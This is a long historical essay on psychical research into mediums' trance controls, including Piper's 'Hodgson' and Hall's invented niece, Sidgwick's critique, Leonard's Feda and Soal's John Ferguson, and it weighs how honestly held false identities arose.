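Because it is hard to prove that a message did not come from a dead man, Flournoy valued cases in which the supposed spirit turned out to be alive. Hude (1913), in *The Evidence for Communication with the Dead*, retold several of them. In April 1881 a Mme Dupond, who had just begun trying automatic writing, received a message supposedly from a young friend, "Rodolphe", that he had died of a haemorrhage of the lungs at eleven o'clock the night before. The supposed spirit described taking communion, saying goodbye to his colleagues and falling peacefully asleep, and added that he was "no longer Catholic". A week later she received a letter from Rodolphe, who was in perfect health.

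Flournoy could see where Mme Dupond's story came from. Rodolphe had delicate lungs, the weather had suddenly turned cold, and a letter she was expecting had not arrived. She was a Protestant and had tried to convert him, but he had joined a Catholic order under a preacher named dom Bruno. In the story he died far from dom Bruno, gave up Catholicism and loved her more than ever. None of this shows that Mme Dupond was dishonest, and until the letter came she had no reason to think that the writing was her own.

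Another medium, Mme Zora, received a message purportedly from an old lady who said that she had died "some time" ago. The woman was still alive, aged ninety-six, and lived for two more months. Mme Zora decided that a deceiving spirit had used her hand, though the message contained only details that she already knew. Her explanation cannot be disproved, but if it is correct, a communicator's name does not show who is speaking.

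Flournoy argued from cases like these that the medium's imagination, the simplest explanation, was probably the right one in less clear cases too. Hude accepted much of his evidence but objected to extending his conclusion so far. These cases prove that an honest person could write a detailed first-person account of a death that had never happened without recognising it as her own invention, but they do not prove that every communicator was imaginary.

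Flournoy also showed how much a medium's successes might depend on forgotten knowledge. At his first sitting, in 1894, Smith described two dark-haired brides and gave the name "Dandiran". Flournoy's mother and her sister had married on the same day in 1853, the sister to a Professor Dandiran. Smith gave more details about Flournoy's mother's family at five later sittings, then never mentioned the family again. Years later, Dandiran remembered that his mother and aunt had once employed Smith's mother as a seamstress and had probably introduced her to Flournoy's family. Smith's mother confirmed that she had known the family, and the facts Smith had given came from the two periods of their acquaintance. Smith had presumably heard the stories as a child. If Flournoy had not known whom to ask, Dandiran's name would have looked like strong evidence for spirits.

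### The control who claimed to be Hodgson

Hodgson died suddenly on 20 December 1905. Eight days later Piper's hand wrote a message from him, and "Hodgson" became one of her regular controls. The living Hodgson had joked that if he died first, he would control her better than anyone, since he knew the difficulties so well.

William James examined the new control in a 120-page report published in 1909. He thought Hodgson was in one way a bad subject for a test, because Piper had known him for eighteen years and he had talked to her trance personalities for hundreds of hours. James listed the ordinary sources that a critic would have to rule out: lucky guesses, gossip, hints from sitters, and things Hodgson had told Piper, either awake or in trance. He considered telepathy, or a cosmic store of memories that a medium might somehow reach, only after these ordinary sources.

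The control sounded like Hodgson. According to the catalogue of the Society for Psychical Research, the long extracts in James's report clearly convey his boisterous personality. Friends recognised his teasing, slang and hearty greetings. The likeness is much less impressive than it would be if the medium had been a stranger to him, because she had worked with him for eighteen years and could imagine how he would greet a friend.

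The control also said that Hodgson had once proposed to a woman, whom James called Huldah Densmore. Several of Hodgson's closest friends knew nothing about it, but she confirmed it. William Newbold, who had been at the sitting, then found that Hodgson had told him about her in letters years before, which Newbold had forgotten. Hodgson had also often asked the controls for personal advice, so he could have told them about her himself. Piper would not have remembered such a conversation when awake, so questioning her could not have shown whether it took place.

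In another case, a woman asked about a ring she had given Hodgson for his fiftieth birthday. The control remembered the gift, partly described its design, and said he had put it in his waistcoat pocket on the day he died. He then told a story about a man who had taken it. The ring later turned up in the waistcoat. The pocket was a good answer, though an easy guess for a man who had been playing handball. The thief seems to have been an invention, but the control did not distinguish between the two.

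According to Psi Encyclopedia, Hodgson left notes for a third report on Piper, but they were indecipherable, so nobody could publish it. If Hodgson had survived death, he would have had every reason to explain the notes, since they contained years of his work on the question of survival. The Hodgson control appeared at many sittings but never made them readable. The notes were a fairer test than his slang, because Piper could not have learned to read them by listening to him talk.

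He could also be slow with much simpler things. In the spring of 1908 George Dorr, a Boston friend of Hodgson's who ran many of the sittings, quoted a poem about the landing of the Pilgrim Fathers and asked whether the control understood who they were. "Something about birds or turkeys," he replied. Dorr realised only afterwards that this must mean Thanksgiving, and the control later explained that he had not been able to think of the word. A confused spirit could believably make that slip, but the link between Pilgrims and turkey would have come just as easily to Piper, who had grown up in New Hampshire.

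Dorr's experiments also led the control to make claims about his own recent activities. Dorr would suggest a phrase and ask the controls to carry it to women in England who practised automatic writing, which is writing without conscious direction. Hude's summary allows the controls' claims to be checked against what these women wrote. On 4 May 1908 "Hodgson" reported that he had said "Turkeys and Birds" to a writer known as Mrs Holland, but she produced no automatic writing during Dorr's experiments. She wrote "mallard" the following December, by which time two investigators in England had read Dorr's records. One of them, Alice Johnson, had talked with her shortly before. On 12 May the control announced that Mrs Holland had received another phrase, "Medusa's head". She first wrote about Medusa a year later.

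Some of his other claims were better supported. During Piper's stay in England in 1906–07, the control said that he had given the word "arrow" to Margaret Verrall, a classical scholar in Cambridge, and that at least "ar" had come through. Verrall had drawn three arrows and tried out words beginning with "ar". Hude thought it unlikely that Piper could have known this well enough to build such a fiction around it. The case is hard to explain if Piper had only ordinary information, unless someone at the sittings gave it away. But "Hodgson" may have found out about the arrows without having delivered the word, since the Medusa announcement shows that he could report a delivery that had not happened.

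Eleanor Sidgwick and J. G. Piddington, who had both known Hodgson, judged the Hodgson control's English sittings and found weaker evidence for his identity than the Americans had. Hodgson had studied at Cambridge and made friends in England before he moved to Boston. If he had survived death, he should have been able to talk to these friends about the years when they knew him best. If the control depended on Piper's memories, it should have been most convincing among the Boston friends she had heard about for years. The English results fit the second explanation better, though there were fewer sittings and some English sitters may have been harder to please.

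According to the society's catalogue, James thought the evidence no more demonstrably true than Piper's earlier material. He suspected that Piper's trance included a "will to personate", a tendency to play whatever part was expected, but he doubted that this explained everything. He felt that some outside will to communicate was probably there as well. He did not decide whether that will was Hodgson's or that of a spirit counterfeiting him, writing, "I remain uncertain and await more facts."

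His feeling came from his whole experience of mediums, which readers of the report cannot share or check. His uncertainty about Hodgson is easier to defend. He had shown that a familiar voice, some private facts and some false stories could come from the same control, but he had no experiment that could distinguish Hodgson from a good imitation.

### Hall and Tanner's six sittings

G. Stanley Hall, the president of Clark University and founder of the American Psychological Association, tried such an experiment in 1909, in six sittings with Piper. Amy Tanner, a research fellow at Clark, assisted him and published their findings the next year as *Studies in Spiritism*, with an introduction and a chapter of comments by Hall.

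Both said that they had begun with open minds. Tanner described her attitude as doubt "that inclined toward belief", according to The Skeptic's Dictionary's *Amy Eliza Tanner (1870-1956)*. Hall's claim is harder to accept, because he was an outspoken sceptic and in the same year published a critique of psychic phenomena, reprinted in Alvarado's *G. Stanley Hall on "Mystic or Borderline Phenomena"* (2014). But the design of the test matters more than his opinions, because a believer could have asked the same questions.

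Most earlier investigators had withheld information from Piper and waited to see what the controls could produce. Hall instead told the "Hodgson" control things that were false, and pretended to have been an old and close friend of Hodgson's. A surviving Hodgson or a control that could read Hall's mind should have known this was untrue. A control that had only the conversation to go on would probably accept the friendship and talk accordingly. "Hodgson" did so, greeting Hall as a friend and joining in reminiscences about their supposed discussions.

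Hall then asked for a dead niece named Bessie Beals, whom he had invented. "Hodgson" found her and passed on messages from her. When Hall finally told him that there was no such person, the control answered that he did know a Bessie Beals and that her mother had asked about her before. Hall insisted that she was fictional, and the control said that he had meant a lady who had asked about the same name. After Hall's next denial, the control admitted a mistake and said, "Her name was not Bessie but Jessie Beals."

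Phinuit had kept trying names on Miss W. in a similar way until she recognised "Mary E. Parker". Hall's test ruled out such a success because no correct name existed. Some earlier sitter might have asked about a Jessie Beals, but that would not have made her Hall's niece or explained why she had sent him messages.

Tanner and Hall concluded that the controls were secondary personalities, which unconsciously collected information from the sitters and other sources and then presented it as messages from the dead. They thought Piper was usually honest, though capable of occasional deception. They also believed they had ruled out telepathy, which goes a little too far, since a control who missed one obvious fact in Hall's mind might in theory still pick up others at other times. But anyone who used telepathy to explain Piper's successes now had to explain why it had failed when Hall was deliberately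 thinking of something that contradicted his words.

### The objections of 1911

Andrew Lang and Eleanor Sidgwick reviewed the book in nearly twenty pages of the Society for Psychical Research's *Proceedings* in 1911. They complained of errors in the report and of the way Hall had deceived the control. Both had written critically about Piper's controls, and Lang had denounced the controls' evasions as vigorously as Hall did, so their objections cannot be put down to simple belief in spirits.

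The errors matter because Tanner wanted to explain the whole published record, including many sittings she had not attended, and because she accused others of inaccurate reporting. The Skeptic's Dictionary, which admires her work, says that she could explain the whole record by secondary personality only if she assumed that the cases that didn't fit were badly reported. That assumption would protect almost any theory. Six sittings were also too few to settle what had happened over twenty-five years. Her general verdict on Piper is therefore weaker than her tone suggests. The Bessie Beals result depends on much less, since Hall invented a niece and the control claimed to have met her.

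The complaint about deception is more relevant to the experiment. Living people often go along with a stranger who claims to remember them, out of politeness or embarrassment. Hodgson himself had thought that communicators were half asleep and easily confused. On that view, Hall had mocked a fragile spirit for confusion he had caused.

Politeness hardly explains why "Hodgson" brought messages from someone who did not exist, though it might explain why he accepted Hall as a friend. If he was dreaming, he could have dreamed up the dead niece after hearing her name, and his statement that another spirit was present could not be trusted without outside confirmation. Hall had to say something false to discover this problem, but it also applies to sessions with honest sitters, who could mention a wrong name or a mistaken belief that the control would be no better able to reject.

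Hall could have designed the test better. He could have given a list of names, some of real dead relatives and some invented, to a person who did not know which were which. The control would have passed if it had produced clear messages from the real relatives and failed to find the others. Hall tried only one invented niece, asked for her himself, and expected the control to fail, so his experiment does not show how often Piper's controls made this kind of mistake.

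Hall's test supplies a comparison that Hodgson's recognition test lacked. None of the strangers whom G.P. did not recognize had pretended to know Pellew. When Hall pretended to be a friend, the "Hodgson" control accepted him. G.P. might not have done the same, since he was a different control from a better period of Piper's mediumship. Still, the result shows that a control's good record with honest friends did not prove it could detect a false one.

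Even allowing for the criticism, the "Hodgson" control could not tell a real dead person from an invented one when a sitter asked for her by name. His mistake about Hall was even more relevant to his own identity, because he had accepted a false friendship as part of his past. If he could acquire a memory from a sitter's remark, he could have acquired his other memories, and even his name, in the same way. Leopold had become Balsamo in a similar way, after Mme B. told Smith that was who he was.

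## Eleanor Sidgwick's case against the controls' claims, 1900–1915

Nine years before Hall invented Bessie Beals, Eleanor Sidgwick had searched the existing records for the same kind of mistake. She was a mathematician, the principal of Newnham College, Cambridge, and the wife of Henry Sidgwick, the first president of the Society for Psychical Research. According to Psi Encyclopedia's *Eleanor Sidgwick*, she had dismissed the well-known medium William Eglinton's performances as conjuring. But she was convinced that Piper had knowledge that could not have come by ordinary means, although her own sittings with Phinuit had produced no such knowledge.

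Eleanor Sidgwick published her first paper on the controls in 1900, in a volume of *Proceedings* that the Society for Psychical Research (1901) completed the following year. In 1915 she published a 652-page study, for which she and her brother Gerald read all the available records of Piper's sittings.

Hodgson had concluded that the dead supplied information and directly used Piper's body to speak and write. Sidgwick accepted the first claim for the sake of argument but argued against the second. She thought the speaker was always Piper, dreaming that she was somebody else.

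Sidgwick admitted that the controls did not seem like parts of the medium Leonora Piper's own mind. Talking to Piper and to her control Phinuit was like talking to two different acquaintances. The two also had separate memories, and Piper's voice and hand could carry on different conversations at the same time. But experimenters had produced all of these effects in hypnotised people whom nobody thought possessed. To prove that a control was someone else, an investigator would have to show that its stream of consciousness continued that person's and not Piper's. Friends of the dead George Pellew could not show this for the control G.P. from a few written phrases, in handwriting unlike Pellew's. Sidgwick compared G.P.'s likeness to Pellew with a quick pen sketch, which takes much less knowledge of the sitter than an oil portrait.

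Her evidence against the controls, taken from both works, makes an argument of six steps.

### 1. They contradict themselves about who they are

Phinuit was an obvious example, but Sidgwick found equally strange claims among the Imperator group. In Hodgson's unpublished notes, "Doctor" said he was Homer and was indignant when anyone doubted it. Another guide, "Mentor", maintained for more than one sitting that he was Ulysses. In December 1896 he said he often saw his son Telemachus and that his wife was always with him, but he apparently did not remember her name, Penelope, until Hodgson suggested it.

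Trouble in using Piper's hand might explain a garbled name, but not why a spirit would give himself the wrong wife and son and defend the story. "Stainton Moses" made a simpler mistake when he sent a message asking Henry Sidgwick whether he remembered the evening they had spent together at Sidgwick's home. Eleanor Sidgwick, as Henry's wife, was well placed to know that the living Moses had never been in the house.

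### 2. They fish, make excuses and shift the blame

In 1895 a Miss Edmunds sat with Piper on behalf of a widow, Mrs M., and asked the control who claimed to be the dead husband for his full name. He wrote it correctly, but Miss Edmunds, who did not know the name, thought it was wrong and asked whether he was sure. He then changed it. Nearly a year later he gave the wrong version again, though by then Miss Edmunds knew the right one. Sidgwick thought the real Mr M. would hardly have given up his own name because a stranger doubted it.

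The controls also made excuses when Hodgson pointed out their mistakes. "Moses" once sent his love to a list of living friends that included Wedgwood. When Hodgson pointed out that Wedgwood was dead, "Moses" replied that he had meant this, and that Wedgwood was sending his love as well. Imperator spoke of an interval between the days of Melchisedek and those of Abraham. Hodgson reminded him that Melchisedek blesses Abraham in the Bible, and the next day Imperator blamed the note-taker, saying, "That is wrongly registered."

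G.P.'s excuses were more sophisticated. When a sitter asked for the names of the members of a certain association, he withheld two, saying that Mrs Howard, who was present, already knew them and that people would attribute a correct answer to thought-transference. He promised to tell Hodgson when they were alone. His reasoning about evidence was sound, but the names he later gave were wrong.

Sidgwick did not think all this was deliberate. She suspected that much of the fishing came from a dreamlike readiness to work any idea into the story. She compared the excuses to the reasons ordinary people invent, and believe, for things they did on impulse.

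### 3. They know no more than Piper

Imperator taught that birds and monkeys have spirits but horses and dogs do not. "Ulysses" called Achilles a murderer who had acted on "an insane impulse". A friend of Pellew's, whom Hodgson called Marte, asked G.P. about "cosmical weather". This was the American philosopher Chauncey Wright's phrase for changes in the universe that, like the weather, follow laws but have no overall direction. G.P. answered, "Emphatically, it is not atmospherical weather." He agreed with Wright that natural law was permanent, and moments later said that Wright knew nothing.

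Hodgson judged G.P.'s philosophy less harshly. But Sidgwick distinguished between someone who knows a subject but has trouble expressing it and someone who talks about what he does not understand. Bad reception might break a good answer into fragments, but it would not normally produce a fluent answer about the wrong kind of weather.

Sidgwick acknowledged in 1915 that Piper, though no intellectual, was less ignorant than these controls. Piper in trance may, like a dreamer, have said things she would reject when awake, but a spiritist could say the same of a half-conscious spirit. Mistakes that fit Piper's own life are better evidence against the controls' claims. G.P., who claimed to be Pellew, said that he had watched his mother brush his clothes and put them away after his death, but the family's manservant had done it. Sidgwick thought that Pellew would not have expected his mother to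 do such a job, but that the idea would have come naturally to a woman of Piper's background.

### 4. Different controls share words and interests

According to the *Web Guide to The Proceedings of the Society for Psychical Research*, the fourth chapter of the 1915 study covers the controls' artificial language and the memories and associations of ideas that different controls shared. The verb "evolute", which controls had in common, is the sort of example that could support an argument based on such overlaps. In 1900 Sidgwick had noticed that the sittings kept returning to domestic details such as new hats and lost pocket-handkerchiefs, which she attributed to Piper's own interest in them.

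This is the weakest of the six steps, at least where it depends on vocabulary. Two people speaking through the same interpreter will both use her favourite words and repeat her mistakes in grammar. Hodgson had already accepted that the language of the messages tended to drift away from what the communicator would have used in life. The word "evolute" came from Piper, but the thought could still have been someone else's. Sitters could also create a false resemblance between controls, since several might talk about the same subject only because Hodgson kept raising it.

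Shared memories are harder to explain by comparing the medium to an interpreter, since a good interpreter does not give one client's recollections to another. But controls who claimed to work together could also claim to have talked to one another. To find out whether Piper was the author of the messages or only passed them on, an investigator would have to study the same supposed author through a different medium.

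Sidgwick compared what Imperator said about Melchisedek through Stainton Moses and through Piper. She found the remarks made through Moses sensible and coherent, as one would expect from an educated man. Piper's Imperator could not consistently place Melchisedek in the right century, even though Hodgson had left Piper a copy of Moses's book a few weeks earlier. Imperator's learning thus changed with the medium, which suggests a different author much more strongly than a shared verb suggests a single one. A believer could still suppose, as Trethewy later did, that an impostor had taken Imperator's name.

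### 5. The convincing controls vouch for the absurd ones

By 1915 Sidgwick had concluded that only G.P. and "Hodgson" had given any evidence of identity. Both were eager to vouch for the other controls, who included a "Julius Caesar" and a "George Eliot" as well as the Imperator group. According to Psi Encyclopedia, "Caesar" sometimes spelled his name with a "z". "George Eliot" reported meeting Francis Bacon, who told her that he was Shakespeare.

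She also said that she had seen "the original Adam Bede", the hero of George Eliot's first novel. Psi Encyclopedia lists this among the absurdities, but Eliot based Adam partly on her father, so "the original" could mean him. Still, a daughter might be expected to say that she had met her father, and she mentioned "the original Adam Bede" in a list of celebrities that included Shelley, Chaucer and Homer.

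G.P. supported "Doctor's" claim to be Homer. Then, in April 1897, Rector warned Hodgson against relying too much on G.P.'s tests, saying that G.P. was now too far from the earth to be clear about them. Sidgwick asked "where are we" if the spirits G.P. guaranteed cast doubt on him.

Hodgson had treated G.P.'s word as a reason to believe in Phinuit and Imperator, but Sidgwick showed that it was an equally good reason to doubt G.P. If all of them came from Piper, it is easy to see why G.P. accepted the others so readily. His acceptance of them does not prove that he was an invention, since an honest man can be taken in by an impostor, and Pellew might have been as gullible about Homer as anyone else.

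### 6. Their accounts of communication are unreliable

The controls often explained how they spoke through Piper, and the 1915 study has about a hundred pages of extracts on their theories. Investigators had used these explanations to excuse failures.

Some of the theories contradicted one another within a week. On 1 February 1897 Rector said the spiritual ether was not made of oxygen and hydrogen. Four days later Imperator said the spiritual body contained air, light and "a large amount of hydrogen", and that ether filled the medium's body until it could hold no more. Physicists of the time also believed in an ether, which they thought carried light. When Hodgson objected to the hydrogen, Imperator changed the substance to "vacium", which he said the next day was known as love.

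Investigators could check whether a control had visited a distant place, though they could not inspect "vacium". Hodgson and Myers, who was sitting with another medium in England, arranged for Piper's controls to try to exchange messages with Myers's group. "George Eliot" claimed to have gone there, seen the sitters and delivered messages. Myers wrote back that there was "not a vestige of truth" in it. She insisted that she had been there and suggested that Myers consider his unspoken thoughts.

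Sidgwick thought these repeated false reports mattered more than the failure itself. A spirit might lose a message on the way, but "George Eliot" described a visit in detail and got all of it wrong. So her account of how she travelled or spoke deserves no special trust, even though nobody can test most of it.

### How a false speaker could bring a true message

In 1915 Sidgwick concluded that the controls were phases or fragments of Piper herself. According to the summary in the Society for Psychical Research's catalogue, she added that they could still have information from the living, and probably also from the dead, that Piper could not have acquired normally. In 1900 she had assumed only for the sake of argument that the dead were a source.

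Sidgwick thought Piper in trance was most like a hypnotised person acting a part at someone's suggestion, except that Piper probably hypnotised herself and took her cues from what the sitters let slip. She did not think Phinuit continued to exist as a separate personality inside Piper between trances.

A control's statement about itself and its statement about a sitter's family can come from different sources, so one may be false and the other true. In March 1894 Hodgson gave Piper, who was in trance, a manuscript by a Dr Wiltse to hold. Later in the sitting "Dr Wiltse" announced, in a confused way, that he was dead and his body was in the water. He also described one of the real Wiltse's unusual experiences well enough for Hodgson to recognise it. Wiltse was alive and well. The experience had already been described in print, so the description does not show any special power, but it was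 correct even though the control's claim to be the dead Wiltse was false.

Sidgwick suggested that a true message from the dead might reach Piper through the sitter's mind. A dead person could influence the sitter by telepathy without the sitter noticing, and Piper would then pick up the impression and mix it with her own ideas, like "a bad mirror". On this theory, Phinuit's false biography is no evidence against survival after death.

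Sidgwick supported the theory partly by pointing out that some sitters did well with Piper while others, including herself, always failed. If a dead man controlled Piper's hand directly, he should have been able to write for one friend as easily as for another. But fishing would produce the same pattern, because an expressive sitter reveals more to a medium than a reserved one does.

Another of her cases has the same weakness. Mrs Howard once handed G.P. a letter, but his description fitted a different letter, the one she thought she had given him. Sidgwick took this as evidence that Piper was reading Mrs Howard's mind. But if Mrs Howard was reacting to each statement as it came, her reactions would have led G.P. to the same mistake.

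The theory is also very hard to test. Sidgwick herself warned that Piper's trance personality would build up its own picture of the dead person over a series of sittings, and that real messages would become harder to tell from Piper's additions.

### Andrew Lang's harsher view

In the same volume of the Society for Psychical Research's *Proceedings*, Andrew Lang called Phinuit "vulgar beyond belief, but also tricky, evasive, false, dishonest". Sidgwick treated most of the falsehoods as a kind of dreaming, while Lang saw them as a sign of bad character. He accepted that a spirit using someone else's brain might be confused, but he saw no reason for it to lie, since an honourable spirit would admit when it did not know something.

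Lang thought that secondary personalities were usually worse than the people they belonged to, and he quoted the proverb "Ale is another man." This let him blame Phinuit without blaming Piper, whom he did not suspect of making inquiries about her sitters. He was less sure about what happened during the trance. A Professor Macalister had let Phinuit see an ink blot on his fingers, and Phinuit told him he was a writer. Lang took this to mean that Piper's ordinary self was wide awake and looking for clues. The incident shows at least that she could see and reason during the trance, but Phinuit could have used her eyes as well as her voice.

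He also compared Piper's sittings with Zulu divination, in which the clients beat the ground when the diviner is right. Both methods let the sitter steer the answer. The comparison fits Phinuit's fishing, but it does not account for facts that nobody in the room knew.

Lang attacked the best known of these cases, the boyhood memories of Lodge's Uncle Jerry. He said only the snakeskin really matched what a surviving brother remembered, and that almost every boy has adventures like the others. But he mentioned only one brother, while Lodge had relied on a second to confirm the rest, and Lang conceded that his memory might be exaggerated.

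Lang was more sceptical than Sidgwick that Piper had learned anything from the dead. Sidgwick believed that a few of Piper's facts had been known, as far as anyone could tell, only to people who had died. Lang questioned whether there were any such facts. He preferred to think that Piper picked up facts by telepathy from living people, including people far away whom only the sitter knew. He based this on his experiments with a crystal-gazer, "Miss Angus", who had described the recent doings of people in India whom she had never heard of. Those people were all alive, so her descriptions could be explained without spirits. Lang admitted that his theory was a wild guess, and he found G.P. at his best very difficult to explain.

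### The spiritists reply

Lodge answered Lang in the society's *Journal*, and Lang replied. James Hyslop wrote the longest defence of spirits, a 649-page report on seventeen sittings with Piper, published in 1901. He believed that he had talked with his dead father and other relatives. By his count, many more of their statements were true than were false or uncertain.

Hyslop argued that if telepathy could reach distant strangers, it should not fail on simple things. Like Hodgson, he saw no reason why telepathy should make some communicators clear and others confused. He thought the communicators' mistakes resembled the lapses of an individual memory. These are reasonable objections to Lang, who wanted to explain everything by telepathy from the living. They are much weaker against Sidgwick, because she allowed that the dead might supply some of the information and that Piper distorted it.

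Hyslop's stronger objection was that Piper would have needed remarkable acting ability to play all the parts, keeping so many characters distinct and having them respond naturally to their relatives and to one another. Sidgwick answered that hypnotised people could act startlingly well and that the sitters helped to build the characters. A communicator usually spoke through Phinuit or G.P. at first, and took over directly only after some practice. This delay gave Piper time to learn the part, though Hyslop's side could say that the new spirit was learning to use the medium.

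Hyslop recognised that Phinuit was unconvincing and that some other controls had given little proof of identity. He did not think this should count against the control claiming to be his father, whose life he knew and could check. But Hyslop's long list of true statements could not show that his father was speaking, since Sidgwick also expected true statements from a control that was only Piper.

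## Feda, John Ferguson and word-association tests, 1920–1937

After Piper, British investigators studied Gladys Osborne Leonard more closely than any other medium. Her control, Feda, told a much shorter life story than Phinuit's, and it was much harder to fault. Feda said she was an Indian ancestor of Leonard's who had died in childbirth around 1800. According to Psi Encyclopedia's *Gladys Osborne Leonard*, Feda had a high, lisping, childlike voice and usually referred to herself in the third person.

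Leonard (1882–1968) came from a well-off Lancashire family that lost its money. She worked in musical theatre, married an actor in 1907, and tried table-tipping with friends, which soon led to trances. Oliver Lodge began sitting with her in 1915. In 1916 the novelist Marguerite Radclyffe-Hall and her partner Una Troubridge began a long investigation of her. Radclyffe-Hall hired detectives to watch Leonard, as Hodgson had done with Piper, and they found no sign that she was gathering information about her sitters. Leonard's stage experience may have helped her produce a child's voice, but it does not show that she did so on purpose.

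Leonard remembered her mother talking about an Indian girl who had married into the family, so the most unusual part of Feda's story was already a family tradition. Feda could have been a real ancestor whom the family remembered, as a believer might conclude, or a secondary personality that took its past from the tradition. Deciding between these explanations would have required Feda to supply a detail that the family did not know and that somebody later found in a document.

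The dates are at least possible. If Feda was Leonard's great-great-grandmother, her child born around 1800 was Leonard's great-grandparent, and the gap between that birth and Leonard's is three generations of about twenty-seven years each. An investigator could have looked for the marriage and the child's baptism in parish registers or, if the couple lived in India, in the East India Company's church records. A missing record would have been weak evidence against the story, because many British men in India lived with Indian women without a church wedding, and clerks often left the mother's name out of baptismal entries. Psi Encyclopedia mentions no such search, and no attempt to find out whether Feda knew an Indian language.

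Investigators took far more trouble over what Feda said about other people. In "book tests", for example, she described a passage in a book at the sitter's home, giving the shelf, the volume and the page. Eleanor Sidgwick examined 532 of these tests. According to the catalogue of the Society for Psychical Research, she classed 92 as successful and 100 as approximately successful, together 36 per cent of the total. (Psi Encyclopedia gives 36 per cent for the partial successes alone, which must be a slip.) In sham tests, which paired such descriptions with books at random, fewer than 5 per cent were even partly successful.

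The gap is large, but a sitter who hopes for a message may find meaning in a vague passage. A fairer test would have mixed real and random passages and had judges assess them without knowing which were which. Even a perfect score would have shown only that Feda knew something about a book, not that she had ever been an Indian bride.

### Troubridge compares Feda with a patient's second personality

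Troubridge knew the medical literature on multiple personality. In 1922 she compared Feda with "Margaret", a childish and mischievous personality in an American patient known as Doris Fischer. Margaret was a useful comparison because researchers could study her as part of Doris, without having to ask whether a dead person had returned.

Feda often acted against Leonard's interests. She tried to give away Leonard's jewellery, and when she was annoyed she refused to appear at sittings, which put Leonard's livelihood at risk. These quarrels do not prove that Feda was a separate person, because a personality can work against the person it belongs to, as Margaret did when she played tricks on Doris.

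Troubridge also described Feda's childishness, her conscientiousness, her lack of human sentiment and the pleasure she took in occupying Leonard's body. Feda knew something of what Leonard did when awake. Her childishness fits her claim to have died young, but by 1922 she had supposedly been dead for more than a century and had spent years talking to educated adults without growing up. Flournoy had suggested another explanation in his study of Hélène Smith, that secondary personalities might be temporary returns to earlier stages of a person's development. On that view, Feda sounded like a child because she was a return to an earlier stage of Leonard's development.

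Unlike Margaret, Feda acted as a go-between for other personalities, who seemed to find it difficult to speak through Leonard directly. Some of them gave lifelike impressions of dead people whom Leonard had never met. Anyone who classed Feda with Margaret still had to explain how Leonard knew what these people were like.

In *Trance Personalities*, a chapter of his 1926 textbook, the psychologist William McDougall drew a similar comparison for trance controls in general. A control usually arrives almost fully formed and claims from the start to be a dead person. The medium stays healthy, loses no memory outside the trance, and is otherwise unchanged. The control does not usually claim the medium's memories as its own or admit that it is tied to her body.

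But McDougall saw no sharp line between controls and other secondary personalities. He described a patient whose second personality insisted that she was a seventeenth-century Spanish gipsy. This personality kept up the part fairly consistently, and the patient and many of the patient's friends believed the claim. "Sleeping Margaret", another of Doris Fischer's personalities, also claimed to be a spirit, but hesitantly and with little effort to prove it. A claim to have died is therefore a poor way to tell a spirit from a secondary personality. McDougall thought that mediums such as Piper and Leonard probably had secondary personalities with wide telepathic powers, though he admitted that some competent investigators disagreed.

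Around 1920 Radclyffe-Hall and Troubridge let Leonard read their first report, which described Feda's behaviour in detail. They knew that this would weaken any later evidence from the communicator in the report. It also made Feda harder to study over a long period. If she remained the same afterwards, this could have been partly because Leonard had read what investigators expected of her. Piper's control Phinuit had changed the spelling of his name after Piper saw Hodgson's version.

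### How Soal's guesses became John Ferguson's memories

Samuel Soal, a London mathematician, reported a different kind of life story in 1926. He had sat with Blanche Cooper, a "direct voice" medium, meaning that the voices at her sittings seemed to come from the air instead of her mouth. Soal was interested in what the voices told him and did not try to settle where they came from.

One of the voices belonged to a communicator named John Ferguson. Soal at first thought Ferguson was a real dead man and began to guess who he might have been. At later sittings Ferguson repeated these guesses and described, as memories, incidents that Soal had only imagined. This seemed to confirm Soal's guesses, but he eventually realised that the incidents had begun as his own conjectures and concluded that Ferguson had never existed.

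This could easily mislead an honest sitter. Suppose a communicator says he died in an accident, and the sitter afterwards wonders whether he was a sailor. At the next sitting the communicator talks about his ship. The sitter then looks for drowned sailors with the communicator's name, finds one from Hull, and wonders whether this is the man. A week later the communicator says he remembers Hull. The sitter now has a name, a trade, a town and a death that fit together, but the sitter himself supplied the trade and the town.

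To notice the mistake, he would need to know whether he made each guess before or after the communicator's statement. If he relied on memory, he might recall only that the communicator had confirmed his research. Dated notes of the sittings and his guesses would show the order. A search of public records could also expose the story if it found no such sailor, but a chance match would falsely seem to confirm it, and a name as common as John Ferguson will match somebody.

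Soal believed that his guesses had reached Cooper by telepathy, and he thought the case for telepathy between sitter and medium was much stronger than people usually admitted. But he may have revealed his guesses through his questions and tone of voice. A sitter who suspects that he is talking to a sailor, for example, is likely to ask about the sea and sound interested when the answer mentions a ship. Hall's prompting of Piper's control was easier to recognize, because he asked for Bessie Beals by name.

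Ferguson could have picked up Soal's false guesses through telepathy or from hints, but either way they would have come from Soal and not from a dead man. To test which it was, Soal could have written down several false guesses, sealed them in an envelope and sent someone who knew nothing about them to the next sitting. If Ferguson still adopted the guesses, hints from the sitter could not explain it.

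### Soal's other communicators

In his report Soal described three other communicators, whose life stories seemed to come from different sources. One claimed to be Soal's brother, who had died in the war at nineteen. He gave accurate details of their childhood and described a buried medallion that nobody knew about, which Soal said he later found in the place indicated. Another communicator's story seemed to come from a newspaper obituary. Soal suspected cryptomnesia, in which a person uses something she has read or heard without remembering learning it.

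The best-known case was Gordon Davis, a school acquaintance whom Soal believed to be dead. The supposed Davis spoke briefly but strongly, in a manner Soal found characteristic of the man. He said he was dead and described his house. Soal later discovered that Davis was alive. The description of the house was accurate, but Davis himself had not known the details at the time of the sitting.

Davis's case resembles that of "Rodolphe", the healthy young man who described his own death in Mme Dupond's automatic writing, because the communicator's most important statement about himself was false. As with John Ferguson, the false part matched what the sitter believed. But if Soal's report is accurate, neither his mind nor Davis's could have supplied the description of the house at the time, and some researchers have cited the case as evidence that a medium can foresee the future.

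Leonard's sittings produced milder examples of the same confusion about who was dead. In a 1922 report, Helen Salter described a good sitting in which Feda could not correctly establish whether a missing man was alive. The report also included an apparent communication from a living person. If controls really met the dead, they should have found it easy to tell who had died.

### Can anyone trust Soal's report?

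Soal later became famous for card-guessing experiments that seemed to prove telepathy and precognition. In 1978 the statistician Betty Markwick showed that he had manipulated the records of his best-known series, which tested Basil Shackleton in the 1940s. Her finding also raised doubts about his reports on Cooper, which depended heavily on his own notes.

Soal's original notebooks on the Cooper sittings came to light many years later. Donald West, a psychiatrist and psychical researcher, examined them and published his findings in 2000. According to the catalogue of the Society for Psychical Research, he found no indication that Soal had altered the records, but he accepted that the report had "many suspicious features". His note dealt with Gordon Davis, so it only indirectly supports the story of John Ferguson. Even unaltered records cannot show that Soal wrote everything down when he said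 he did, or that he recorded every remark he made to the medium.

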